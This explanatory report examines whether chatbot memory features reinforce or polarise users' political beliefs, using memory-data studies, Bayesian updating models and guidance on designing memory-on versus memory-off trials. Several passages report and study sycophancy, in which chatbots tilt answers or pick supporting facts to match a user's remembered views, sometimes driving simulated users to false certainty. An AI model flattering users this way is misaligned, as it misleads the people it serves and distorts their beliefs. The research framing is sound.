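# Does chatbot memory reinforce or polarise political beliefs?

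## What chatbot memory stores and what it means to reinforce or polarise a belief

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, runs on a large language model, software that writes a reply by continuing the text it receives. When ChatGPT launched in 2022, each new conversation started without information from earlier ones. Since April 2024, OpenAI has let it carry information from one conversation into the next, and Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have gained similar features. Memory here means information from a user's earlier conversations that a chatbot stores or retrieves and includes in the text the model receives when it answers.

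People also ask chatbots about candidates, parties and policies, so memory could have a political effect. If the system has stored a note that a user dislikes a party, it might describe that party's record in a way that favours the user's view. The user might then become more confident in that view, and users on opposite sides might move further apart. Researchers now have a good deal of evidence on how memory changes answers, but trials that randomly switch memory on or off are only starting to provide evidence on how it changes beliefs.

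### From a remark to an answer

Suppose a user, Ana, asks ChatGPT for help with a cover letter and mentions that she is glad of the new tariffs. That remark can affect a later answer only if the system records it. While writing a reply, ChatGPT can use its "bio" tool to create, update and delete memory entries. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, traced such entries back to the messages that triggered them. An entry is typically a short restatement in the third person. For example, when one user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana."

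The system stores the entry separately from the chat that produced it, so deleting the chat does not delete the entry. Weeks later, Ana asks how the tariffs have affected the country. The software looks for stored information that seems relevant and may add it to the new conversation. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* compares this to the way custom instructions are added, which are standing directions a user can write for the chatbot. If the software adds the note about Ana, the model uses both the note and her question to write its answer.

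Memory does not change the model itself. Ana and her neighbour can ask the same model the same question and get different answers because different text accompanies the question. (OpenAI may also use chats to train later models, but a separate setting controls that.) A researcher can therefore ask the question again without the extra text. The two experimental conditions are called "memory on" and "memory off", depending on whether the chatbot can use information from earlier conversations.

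Even with memory on, ChatGPT may answer a political question without using anything it has stored. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, it searches a user's history only when the context seems likely to help. Memory can also affect the web searches ChatGPT runs before answering. OpenAI's example is a restaurant search that takes account of the user's diet. A stored fact about the user's politics could presumably shape a news search in the same way, so that the answer would draw on different articles.

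### Requested notes, automatic notes and synthesised profiles

The first version of ChatGPT's memory, in April 2024, was a list of saved memories. A user could add to it by writing, for example, "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". ChatGPT could also add a detail unasked when it looked useful for later. The user could find and delete each item separately.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that builds a picture of the user from many past chats. At first this supplemented the saved list. In June 2026 OpenAI announced a much stronger version in *Dreaming*, which describes it as the foundation of memory for all users. The rollout began with paying subscribers in the United States and was to reach free accounts over the following weeks. The new system also updates its notes as time passes, so a note that someone is going to Singapore in July becomes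 a note that they went. Users can switch back to the old list where OpenAI offers the option.

Political leanings are harder to trace in a synthesised profile than in a saved memory. A saved memory usually comes from something the user said at a particular moment, but a profile composed from hundreds of chats could capture a leaning that the user never stated, and no single line would correspond to it.

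OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory on whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and constraints, and stays current. These aims make sense for a vegetarian who wants recipes, but they fit political questions less well, because the effect of a tariff on prices doesn't depend on who asks. OpenAI's announcement lists no test of whether answers on contested subjects stay the same from one user to the next.

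Users can see much of what the system holds. They can read a memory summary and type corrections into it, or select "Don't mention this again" for a topic, which makes references to it rarer but doesn't delete the underlying source. A Sources panel below some answers lists the past chats, saved memories or files that contributed. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary can omit details and that the panel may not show every factor that shaped a response, so political information may reach the model even if none appears in the summary.

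Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns it on again. To remove a fact for good, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where it first came up, and any file or connected app that also contains it. The Columbia Journalism Review overview *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes a July 2025 finding by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology that chatbots sometimes deleted memories on request and sometimes brought deleted ones back. This finding predates the current version of dreaming. For a single question, a user can open a temporary chat, which creates no memories, and choose at the start whether it may read existing ones.

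Two details of these controls matter for research. OpenAI uses "memory" more broadly than the definition above, since its feature can draw on custom instructions, uploaded files and, on some plans, a connected Gmail account. Even with memory off, the model can often see the user's full name, general location and usage data, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy.

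Dash and colleagues group Claude and Gemini with ChatGPT as systems that retain and recall information from past conversations. They cite Anthropic's 2025 announcement of memory for teams at work, and a Google post from the same year that introduced temporary chats and new personalisation features in Gemini. Most research on stored memories and politics concerns ChatGPT, and its results may not apply to products that select and summarise information differently.

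### What 2,050 stored memories contained

The best look so far at real memories comes from Dash and colleagues. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant used their right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, to get a copy of their data, and then donated it. Sixty-five participants had memory entries, 2,050 in total. These entries came from 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 exchanges, so ChatGPT saved an entry about once every eleven exchanges in those conversations.

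The system created 96% of the memory entries without an explicit request from the user. To estimate this share, the researchers searched users' messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", and found only 84 explicit requests. The search would miss requests worded differently, so the true share may be a little lower, but it would be much lower only if the search had missed a great many requests.

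The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify the entries, giving it the legal definitions. It marked 28% as containing personal data in the GDPR's sense, most often names and details of economic or social identity. It marked 52% as containing psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure over career decisions. Of these psychological entries, 73% recorded desires and 11% recorded beliefs, a category that includes a person's self-image and values as well as opinions about the world. The psychological labels seem reliable, since they matched those of human annotators 93% of the time. The personal data labels matched only 74% of the time.

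GPT-4o compared the memory entries with each user's full history. It classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing what the user had said, 14% as following logically from it, and 9% as having weak support or none.

Few stored memories record political views. Of 2,050 entries, 151 (7%) fell into the categories of data that the GDPR specially protects, which include health and political opinions. Health made up 61% of the 151 and political opinions 2%, or about three entries. About 5% of the users with memories, or three people, had a political opinion stored. The real number could easily be several times larger, because the counts are small and human annotators disagreed with the labelling method on personal data a quarter of the time, but it would still be low.

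A memory entry about a person's job, home region or religion can still hint at how they vote without stating an opinion, and a language model can pick up the hint. The count also covers only the list of separate notes, so it doesn't show how often the profiles that dreaming now composes include politics. Company policy doesn't establish what memory stores either. OpenAI's *Your year with ChatGPT* states that ChatGPT is trained not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks, but health was the most common sensitive subject in the donated data.

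### How many people ask about elections

Estimates of how many Americans use AI for election information range from 8% to 40%. The 8% figure comes from *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), which reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults in mid-October 2026, three weeks before the midterm elections. The 40% figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC) and the Carter Center, two American civic organisations. The Center for Information Technology Policy compares the two estimates and attributes the difference to "how you ask".

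Other surveys show that estimates of chatbot use depend on what the question asks. Pew asked about chatbots and about one year's elections. Verasight asked 1,000 adults in April about using chatbots to inform themselves on politics in general, and 56% answered "never", so as many as 44% do so at least occasionally (*Views on AI in elections*, 2026). Estimates also depend on which answers count as use. In an earlier Pew Research Center survey, 9% of adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes and another 16% did so rarely, so the total is 25% if "rarely" counts and 9% if it doesn't. Asking about "AI" instead of "chatbots" can raise the figure further, because 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

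The narrow figure, 8% of adults, is more relevant to memory because reading a summary above a list of search results creates no conversation for a chatbot to store. That is still about one in six of the 49% who use chatbots. It probably understates political use, because someone who asks whether tariffs raise prices may not think of that as looking for election information.

### Prior, posterior and the comparison that defines the effect

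A prior is what a user believes before consulting the AI, and a posterior is what the user believes afterwards. For example, suppose Ana rates her agreement with the claim that the tariffs have helped the country on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). If her rating is 70 before she asks ChatGPT and 67 after she reads the answer, her prior is 70 and her posterior is 67.

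Memory reinforces a belief when the user ends closer to the prior, or more confident in it, than with memory off. Ana's support fell a little after the chat, but suppose that with memory off she would have read a different answer and ended at 62. Memory then kept her closer to where she began, so it reinforced her belief. Confidence needs a separate question, because Ana might end at 62 in both conditions and feel much surer of her position in one of them.

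Polarisation concerns groups. It means that the gap between the beliefs of opposed groups is wider than in some comparison condition, and the size of the effect, even its direction, depends on which condition that is. In this invented example, supporters and opponents of the tariffs each put a question to the chatbot:

| | Before the chat | After, memory off | After, memory on |
|---|---|---|---|
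| Supporters' average | 70 | 62 | 67 |
| Opponents' average | 30 | 38 | 33 |
| Gap | 40 | 24 | 34 |

With memory on, the gap between the groups narrowed from 40 points before the chat to 34 after it, compared with 24 when memory was off. Memory therefore polarised the groups relative to chatting without it, even though they ended closer together than they began. A claim of polarisation has to name its comparison, because the same experiment can support opposite conclusions.

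Extremity is how far one person's belief lies from the midpoint of the scale, which here is 50. Ana is at 70, so her extremity is 20. A man who moves from 45 to 55 changes sides, but his extremity stays at 5.

These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose Ana would stay at 70 with memory off but rises to 85 with memory on. Her extremity increases from 20 to 35, and if her opponents stay where they were, the gap between the camps grows. But she has also moved further from her prior, so this is not reinforcement as defined above unless her confidence has risen too. Most people would still say the chatbot had hardened her views. A study that measures only one of these quantities can miss changes in the others.

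None of them can be measured from the chatbot's answer. Slant is how far the text of an answer favours one party or side, as scored by human or AI judges. The Center for Information Technology Policy measured slant and found that ChatGPT's answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party with memory on. Ana may skim a slanted answer, discount it, or already know everything in it, in which case her posterior will equal her prior. A tenth of a point on a judge's scale doesn't correspond to any fixed change in her belief, so finding out whether her belief moved requires asking her.

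## How a remembered opinion could change a later belief

Researchers often describe belief change with a rule that combines what a person thought before with what they have just learned. The rule shows where memory could affect a belief and when it would move two users' beliefs further apart. It works best for claims that will turn out to be true or false. Suppose Ana and her neighbour Ben, who opposes the tariffs, each estimate the probability that factory employment will be higher a year from now. Ana's estimate is 70% and Ben's is 30%.

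### The updating rule

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. Ana's 70% gives odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 0.85 for Ana. Ben's 30% gives −0.85, and a belief of 50% gives 0. On this scale, a piece of evidence adds the same amount wherever a person starts. For example, evidence that moves one person from 50% to 60% would move another from 90% to about 93%.

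The rule is:

posterior log odds = a × prior log odds + b × AI log odds

Here a is the weight that users give their own prior and b is the weight they give the chatbot's estimate. Under Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a probability, both weights are 1 if the chatbot's estimate starts from 50% and reflects only evidence that the user lacks. If Ana and such a chatbot both arrived at 70%, she should end at 84%, because their separate evidence points the same way. If they had both read the same news, weights of 1 would count it twice. Weights of 0.5, which average the two estimates, would make more sense, and Ana would stay at 70%.

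Real weights may be different. Mobius and Niederle found that people who received feedback about their own ability gave almost full weight to their priors and too little to the new signals. The pattern was much weaker when the feedback didn't concern their self-image. Political opinions may matter to people's self-image too, so a could be well above 0.5 for a question about tariffs.

Chatbots seldom answer a political question with a percentage. When they don't, the "AI log odds" stand for the probability a reader would infer from the facts and arguments in the answer. Memory can shift that probability without adding false statements, for instance by changing which true facts the answer includes.

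### Counting one opinion twice

Call the user's prior log odds P and the chatbot's memory-off estimate E. Suppose that with memory on, the chatbot shades its estimate towards the user's side by adding a fraction k of the prior, which makes the estimate E + kP. Putting this into the rule gives:

posterior log odds = aP + b(E + kP) = (a + bk)P + bE

The prior now counts twice, once directly and once through the chatbot's answer, so its total weight rises from a to a + bk. In an extreme case, the chatbot has no information about factory employment and returns Ana's 70%. If she treats this as an independent forecast and gives both figures full weight, she ends at 84% even though she has received no new evidence.

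Economists use the term correlation neglect for treating a source as independent evidence when it partly repeats something already counted. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment at the University of Bonn that measured it. Participants estimated how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers each produced an independent signal, for example 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best estimate was the average, 7.75. One group saw those four numbers. The other saw the 12 and then three averages that each combined the 12 with one of the remaining signals (10.5, 11 and 6). The instructions explained how these numbers were calculated, so participants could work backwards to the original signals. Simply averaging the four messages counted the 12 more than once and gave 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second,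 and the groups differed in the predicted direction in nine of ten such tasks.

Most participants either corrected for the repetition almost completely or hardly at all. Tripling the payment for accuracy didn't reduce the error. The error essentially disappeared when the problem had only two computers and one averaged message. Most people also answered correctly when they worked through both versions of the full problem, which drew their attention to the overlap.

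This evidence gives reasons both to doubt and to expect that chatbot users would make the same mistake. Ana has only one prior and one answer to combine, which is about as simple as the version of the experiment in which people made no mistake. But the Bonn participants knew exactly how the messages overlapped, whereas Ana doesn't know whether the chatbot used her remark about tariffs or how much the remark changed the answer.

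*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives the expected error of a person who wrongly treats their own information and an AI's as independent. The error includes a penalty proportional to the overlap between the two.

### Why the result looks like confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is a different error, made by the reader. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, modelled a person who begins undecided between two hypotheses and receives a long series of independent signals. Whenever a signal contradicts the hypothesis they currently favour, there is some chance they misread it as support. They don't know they do this, and otherwise follow Bayes' rule.

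Such people are overconfident on average, since they remember some contrary evidence as favourable. If the bias is strong enough, they can become almost certain of a false hypothesis however much evidence they receive. Rabin and Schrag drew on a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty judged studies of whether it deters crime. Supporters reported becoming more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents less favourable.

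A user who correctly reads an answer shaded toward their views can end up with much the same belief as a user who resists contrary evidence. A researcher who knew Ana's prior, her posterior and the memory-off answer would estimate the weight on her prior as a + bk, and might conclude that she resists contrary evidence. In fact, she gave normal weight to the answer she read, which already leaned her way. Thaler and Wang (2026) built a trial of chatbot memory around this resemblance in *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*.

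Giving both users the same answer would separate correlation neglect from confirmation bias. Correlation neglect would have no effect, because neither user's prior would have shaped the text, but people with confirmation bias would still read it differently. The two errors also need different remedies, since switching memory off stops the chatbot from slanting its answers towards remembered opinions but does not stop readers from misreading unwelcome evidence.

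### Ana and Ben with memory off and on

In this example, both weights are 0.5. With memory off, the chatbot gives Ana and Ben the same estimate, 40%, which is −0.41 in log odds. Ana's posterior is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.41) = 0.22, or about 55%. With memory on, the chatbot tells Ana 45% and Ben 35%. The gaps below are calculated from unrounded figures.

| | Ana | Ben | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
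| Before the chat | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| Chatbot's estimate, memory off | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Belief after the chat, memory off | 55% | 35% | 21 |
| Chatbot's estimate, memory on | 45% | 35% | 10 |
| Belief after the chat, memory on | 58% | 32% | 26 |

Memory reinforces both beliefs. As in the earlier tariff example, it also leaves the pair about 5 points more polarised than they would be with memory off, but no more polarised than they were before the chat.

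The fall from 40 points depends on the weights. On the log-odds scale, the final gap equals the original gap multiplied by a + bk. In the example, k is about a quarter, so the multiplier is 0.5 with memory off and about 0.62 with memory on. If Ana and Ben instead gave their priors full weight, as people nearly did in the experiments on ability, and kept b at 0.5, the same estimates would leave them 40 points apart with memory off and 44 points apart with memory on. Memory would then polarise them on either comparison. Whether a chatbot with memory brings people closer together than they began therefore depends on how users weigh their priors and the chatbot's answers, as well as on the answers themselves.

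### A reason for the shading, and who sees through it

So far the shading has been an assumption, but in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) derive it from the AI's objective. In their model, the AI has more information than the user about some fact that affects the user's interests. Its objective rewards both accuracy and the user's perceived welfare, meaning how well off the user believes they are. Good news about a policy the user favours raises perceived welfare, so the AI does best by tilting its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

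This objective is a simplification, but it resembles a common explanation for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) attribute sycophancy to training on human feedback, because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

In Egorov and Sonin's model, the effect of an AI's tilt toward a user's politics depends on how well the user anticipates it. Sophisticated users expect the tilt and filter out the predictable political part of the AI's messages. They still learn less than they would from a neutral adviser, because accommodating their politics makes the AI's messages less responsive to the facts. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information, so their political preferences influence their factual beliefs and they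 polarise.

The model also separates what a user wants to be true from what the user thinks is true. Egorov and Sonin find that the distortion is mildest when the two coincide and matters most when they diverge, which is the opposite of what the familiar story about echo chambers suggests. By this reasoning, Ana, who likes the tariffs and expects them to create jobs, is at less risk than a user who likes them but expects them to fail. A stored note that a user is glad of the tariffs could describe either person. The rule with a single P for each user also leaves out this distinction, so an experiment that records only participants' beliefs could overlook the users whom memory affects most.

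### When memory would leave the gap alone or narrow it

Users who know that a source flatters them can allow for it. In the notation above, Ana would subtract kP from the chatbot's estimate before using it, and would end at 55% whether memory was on or off. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, work out a model of two users with opposed priors who do this. It gives the change in the gap between them as:

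change in gap = w × [2(β − β̄) − original gap]

where w is the weight on the advice, β is how far the chatbot leans towards each user and β̄ is how far users expect it to lean. If the chatbot flatters exactly as much as they expect, the first term is zero and the advice narrows the gap, however heavy the flattery. Only flattery beyond what they expect works against the narrowing.

Their experiment fits this account. The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, after stating which way they leaned. The ordinary chatbot raised more arguments for the person's leaning than against it, yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who made the same decisions without a chat. When the chatbot was instructed to be more flattering, most of this narrowing disappeared, but people did not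 end up further apart than those who had no chat. Most of the decisions were not political and none involved stored memories, so the experiment is better evidence for the discounting mechanism than for the size of any effect of memory.

In a trial, switching memory on could raise β in the formula without changing β̄, because participants who have never used a chatbot that remembers them may not expect its answers to lean their way. A short trial could then find a widening that shrinks as users get used to the feature. But even a user who allows for the average amount of shading will still misjudge particular answers, because ChatGPT draws on memory for some questions and ignores it for others.

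Knowing that a chatbot may flatter them doesn't always protect people. Chandra and colleagues simulated an ideally rational user who knows that a chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to infer how sycophantic it is from its replies. This user became dangerously sure of a false claim less often than an unsuspecting one, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot. In studies the same paper reviews, some real users grew sceptical when they noticed a chatbot flattering them, while others accepted the flattery as valid or even welcomed it.

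Memory could also help a chatbot change someone's mind. Suppose Ana mentioned that she supports the tariffs because her brother works in a steel mill. A chatbot that remembers this can discuss what happened to steel jobs after earlier tariffs, whereas one without memory might discuss consumer prices, which were never her concern. If the evidence on steel jobs is discouraging, the answer will push harder against her prior than a generic answer would, and k could even turn negative. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) reports a simulation in which language models played the people. Adapting answers to a person's profile increased a model's influence both when the researchers told it to agree and when they told it to disagree.

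Finally, memory may change how much users trust the chatbot, and this can outweigh the effect of shading. If the memory-on estimates stay at 45% and 35%, but being remembered makes users trust the chatbot more, so that a (the weight on their priors) falls to 0.25 and b (the weight on the chatbot's estimate) rises to 0.75, Ana and Ben end at about 52% and 34%. That gap of 18 points is smaller than the 21 points with memory off, even though the chatbot still gives them different answers. If memory instead makes them suspicious and the weights are reversed, they end at about 64% and 31%, a gap of 33 points. Suspicion helps if it leads users to correct for the shading, but if they only listen less, their priors count for more.

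If a person doesn't fully trust a source, a message that seems to support a claim can leave their belief in the claim unchanged or even lower it. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models a person who thinks a message may come either from the process its source is supposed to follow or from some other process. In this model, the message can have that effect if the other process tends to produce the same message when the claim is false. A user who thinks a chatbot "only says that because it knows I'm a Republican" reasons in roughly this way.

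### What repeated use could do

Memory could also create a feedback loop. Ana reads an answer that favours her opinion, becomes more confident in it, and says so in her next conversation. The system stores this stronger opinion, its next answer favours her side even more, and her confidence grows again.

Chandra and colleagues simulated a loop of this kind within single conversations of 100 rounds. Each simulated user began undecided, at 50% confidence, and in each round stated an opinion drawn from their current belief. The chatbot replied either with a random true fact or with whatever claim best supported that opinion. Some users quickly became confident of the truth and others of the falsehood, although all updated rationally on the assumption that the chatbot was impartial. When the chatbot always replied with the supporting claim, half of the users reached 99% confidence in the false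 claim. Limiting it to true facts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because it could still select facts that supported the user's opinion.

Batista and Griffiths (2026) show mathematically in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that if a chatbot generates examples that fit a user's hypothesis, and the user treats them as independent evidence, the user grows increasingly certain without getting closer to the truth. To test this, they gave 557 people three rounds to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three are even. Of those who saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used an unmodified chatbot. The unmodified chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as a deliberately flattering one did.

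Neither study involved memory. The updating rule gives some indication of what memory might add, but its predictions vary a great deal with the details. Suppose a = b = 0.5 again, and Ana and Ben ask the same question many times. If the stored notes never change and the chatbot keeps answering 45% and 35%, they settle at those figures and stay 10 points apart. With memory off, they would both settle at 40%. If the notes are updated as their views change, the chatbot shades its answers less as they converge. After three chats they would be about 10 points apart, compared with 5 with memory off, and the gap would keep closing. But if they give their priors full weight, with b still at 0.5, the gap in log odds grows by about an eighth with each chat and doubles after six.

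All three predictions assume that users treat each answer as fresh evidence. This is a kind of correlation neglect, since a careful person would hardly change their mind on hearing the same estimate a third time. The predictions also hold a, b and k fixed, but users might learn to discount the chatbot or come to rely on it more. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly converged more after a chat than those who used it less often. Perhaps people learn with experience to allow for flattery, although frequent users may differ from others in many other ways. The predictions also leave out what happens between conversations, when people read the news, argue with their neighbours and forget what the chatbot told them.

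The claim that memory's effect on beliefs compounds over time is a conjecture. Simulations can show that a feedback loop is possible under stated assumptions, but not how much weight real users give a chatbot's answers by their tenth conversation. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign users to have memory on or off for weeks or months, and record the chatbot's answers and the users' beliefs at each step.

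## Setting up a fair comparison of memory on and memory off

To measure the effect of memory, a researcher has to compare two conditions that differ only in memory. This is hard to do with commercial chatbots, and a poor choice at any step can produce a difference that memory didn't cause or hide one that it did.

### Choosing what to vary

Researchers have the most control when they write the memory themselves. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) placed one sentence about the user, such as "The user identifies as a Republican", before an election question and changed nothing else. Even a single sentence can combine two influences, because the model may infer the user's views from a party label and may also agree with a stated opinion. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) therefore tested labels and opinions separately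 and together.

When researchers write a memory for an experiment, it is usually about politics and the model always receives it. Few real memories are about politics, and ChatGPT often doesn't pass them to the model. The experiment therefore shows how a model responds when it receives a political memory, and would probably overestimate the effect for the average user.

Profiles extracted from conversations are more realistic. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier sessions, another group's received a summary of a survey, and the third group's received no information about the person. If a summary omits the user's politics, the memory-on chatbot has no political information to use, and a finding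 of "no effect" reflects that omission. Akbulut and colleagues first ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and read the conversations to check that the personalisation worked.

A full conversation history preserves hints that a summary would drop, but the researcher can't easily tell which remark mattered. Adding an arbitrary history also doesn't reproduce a real account. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users paste the same prompts into their own accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without any user information and 35% of the time in real accounts. Adding strangers' chat histories to the prompt produced less variety than the real accounts did, while adding short written profiles tended to produce more. Even a profile that produces the same variety as real accounts could shift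 the answers in the wrong direction.

Turning memory on and off in users' own accounts is the most realistic option, but it adds a different amount of information for each person. In Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, 766 of 1,200 people who donated their ChatGPT data had at least one stored memory. If turning memory on moved answers by 0.3 points for those people and not at all for the rest, the average effect would be 0.19 points, even though nobody's answers moved by that amount.

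Researchers can also create new accounts and try to add memories to them, but ChatGPT determines what is saved. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT saved a statement supporting diversity programmes to one account's memory at the first attempt. It didn't save support for gun rights to the Republican account's memory after 11 prompts, and did so only when the researchers changed their approach. Two accounts meant to differ only in party can therefore also differ in how much ChatGPT has saved.

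### What "off" leaves in place

Some ChatGPT accounts have separate settings for saved memories and chat history. Turning off saved memories also turns off chat history, but turning off chat history leaves saved memories in use. Participants told only to "turn off memory" could therefore end up in different conditions. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" removes custom instructions and plugins as well as memory. If Ana's custom instructions mention her politics, a researcher could mistake the effect of removing them for the effect of turning off memory.

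No setting removes all information about the user. The chatbot can often still see the user's name and location, and OpenAI may still use limited context from earlier conversations for safety in rare, high-risk situations. Suppose Ana's location alone tilts her answer by 0.2 points and memory raises the tilt to 0.3. The difference between memory on and memory off is 0.1, which correctly measures the effect of turning memory on but understates how much the answer depends on who she is. To measure the whole effect, a researcher would need a third condition that also hides her name and location.

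Running the test can also change the memory, because a question asked with memory on becomes part of the history that later answers may use. Search engines had a short-lived version of this problem. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) searched Google for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters, and the second search returned results about its shops in Hawaii. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so they waited eleven minutes between searches. Waiting won't clear a chatbot's memory, but asking in a temporary chat avoids adding to it. Turning off ChatGPT's chat-history setting also affects the memory, because OpenAI then schedules what it derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days.

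Researchers who build their own chatbot can define exactly what "memory off" means. Thaler and Wang have every participant talk to an AI interviewer and vary only whether a second AI assistant can read that conversation. Any effect of the interview itself is therefore the same in both conditions.

### Who decides which users have memory

Suppose a survey finds that Republicans and Democrats are 50 points apart among people who keep memory on, and 40 points apart among people who turn it off. Memory may have widened the gap, or people with strong views may chat more and like being remembered, in which case the 10-point difference would exist without memory. Adjusting for age, education or party helps only if the survey measured the ways the two groups of users differ.

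Random assignment solves this problem, because a coin toss has no connection with anyone's politics. To compare answers, researchers can more simply ask the same question in the same account with memory on and memory off. A study of beliefs needs separate groups, because once Ana has read one answer, she can't return to her prior belief and read the other.

A study needs a memory-off group even if it measures people before and after they use the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues found that how close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they thought it was, depended more on repeated contact than on personalisation. Without the group that used a chatbot with no information about its users, the researchers could have mistaken those changes for effects of memory.

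The groups also have to stay comparable until the end of the study. Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who missed a daily session, which is a common rule in studies of this kind. If memory makes a chatbot more engaging, bored participants might drop out of the memory-off group more often, and the remaining participants in the two groups would no longer be comparable. Analysing only the participants who open the chatbot creates the same risk if memory affects who opens it.

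Randomisation alone doesn't show whether memory affects the people who would choose it. To study this, Thaler and Wang ask participants what they would pay for memory before assigning it. They give 2% of the participants who receive AI help the setting they chose, so that their answers have real consequences. They exclude this 2% from the main comparison.

### Separating memory from random variation

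A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) repeated test questions in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with memory disabled. Two attempts at the same question received different marks about 5% of the time, even though most of the questions had a single correct answer. Answers to open-ended political questions can vary more.

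Hannák and colleagues measured the noise in web search results by running two identical control accounts. Any difference between these accounts' results had to be noise, so they counted only differences beyond that level as personalisation. A chatbot study can measure noise in the same way by comparing two memory-off answers to the same question. The Center for Information Technology Policy asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off.

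In the invented example below, Ana and Ben each ask about the tariffs four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Judges score each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each person's on-off difference is the average gap between the scores of an "on" answer and an "off" answer across all four possible pairs, ignoring which score is higher.

| | Ana (supports tariffs) | Ben (opposes tariffs) | Average |
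|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers, memory off | +0.2, +0.4 | 0.0, +0.3 | |
| Two answers, memory on | +0.5, +0.7 | −0.4, −0.1 | |
| On-off difference | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Difference between the two "off" answers | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Excess over random variation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Shift towards the user's own side | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

A researcher who looked only at the on-off difference would report 0.35, but two answers without memory already differ by 0.25. The excess of 0.10 suggests that memory changes the answers. It doesn't measure how far memory moves them towards the user. For that, the researcher subtracts the average "off" score from the average "on" score and counts movement towards the user's side as positive, which gives 0.35 here. (That this equals the on-off difference is a coincidence.)

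If memory pushed some answers towards users' views and others away, the average shift could be zero while the excess stayed positive. The excess would also be positive if memory only made answers more erratic. The researcher can check for this by comparing the two "on" answers with each other.

We can test whether the shift is luck by reassigning the labels "on" and "off", which would be arbitrary if memory had no effect. There are six ways to label two of Ana's four answers "on" and six ways to do the same for Ben, making 36 combinations. Only the actual labelling gives an average shift as large as 0.35 towards the users' own sides, so chance alone would produce a shift that large about 3% of the time. Hagar used the same reasoning on a much larger set of answers, swapping the labels at random 100,000 times.

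Testing both settings at nearly the same time avoids differences caused by changes to the model. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested nominally the same OpenAI model two months apart and found that its behaviour had reversed. If researchers collected memory-off answers in September and memory-on answers in November, they could mistake a software update for an effect of memory.

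### Controls that narrow the explanation

Even a difference larger than random variation might not come from the memory's content, because any extra text can alter an answer. Hagar therefore included a placebo memory, a note that the user keeps a houseplant. If this note changed answers as much as a party label did, the label's political meaning couldn't explain the change.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo put strangers' conversations before factual multiple-choice questions, which is close to a placebo test for whole histories. For 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer that hadn't appeared in ten attempts without a history. This suggests that irrelevant history can affect answers, but ten more attempts without a history might also have produced some new ones. A second set without a history would have shown how many to expect.

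Web search adds another source of variation, because the articles a chatbot finds can change from hour to hour. Hagar gave the models the same ten search results in the same order for each question, and paired every memory-on answer with a memory-off answer from the same model. Fixing the results isolates how memory affects which ones a model uses. But it also excludes any effect memory has on the search itself, so a study with fixed results could find little change even if real users see different articles.

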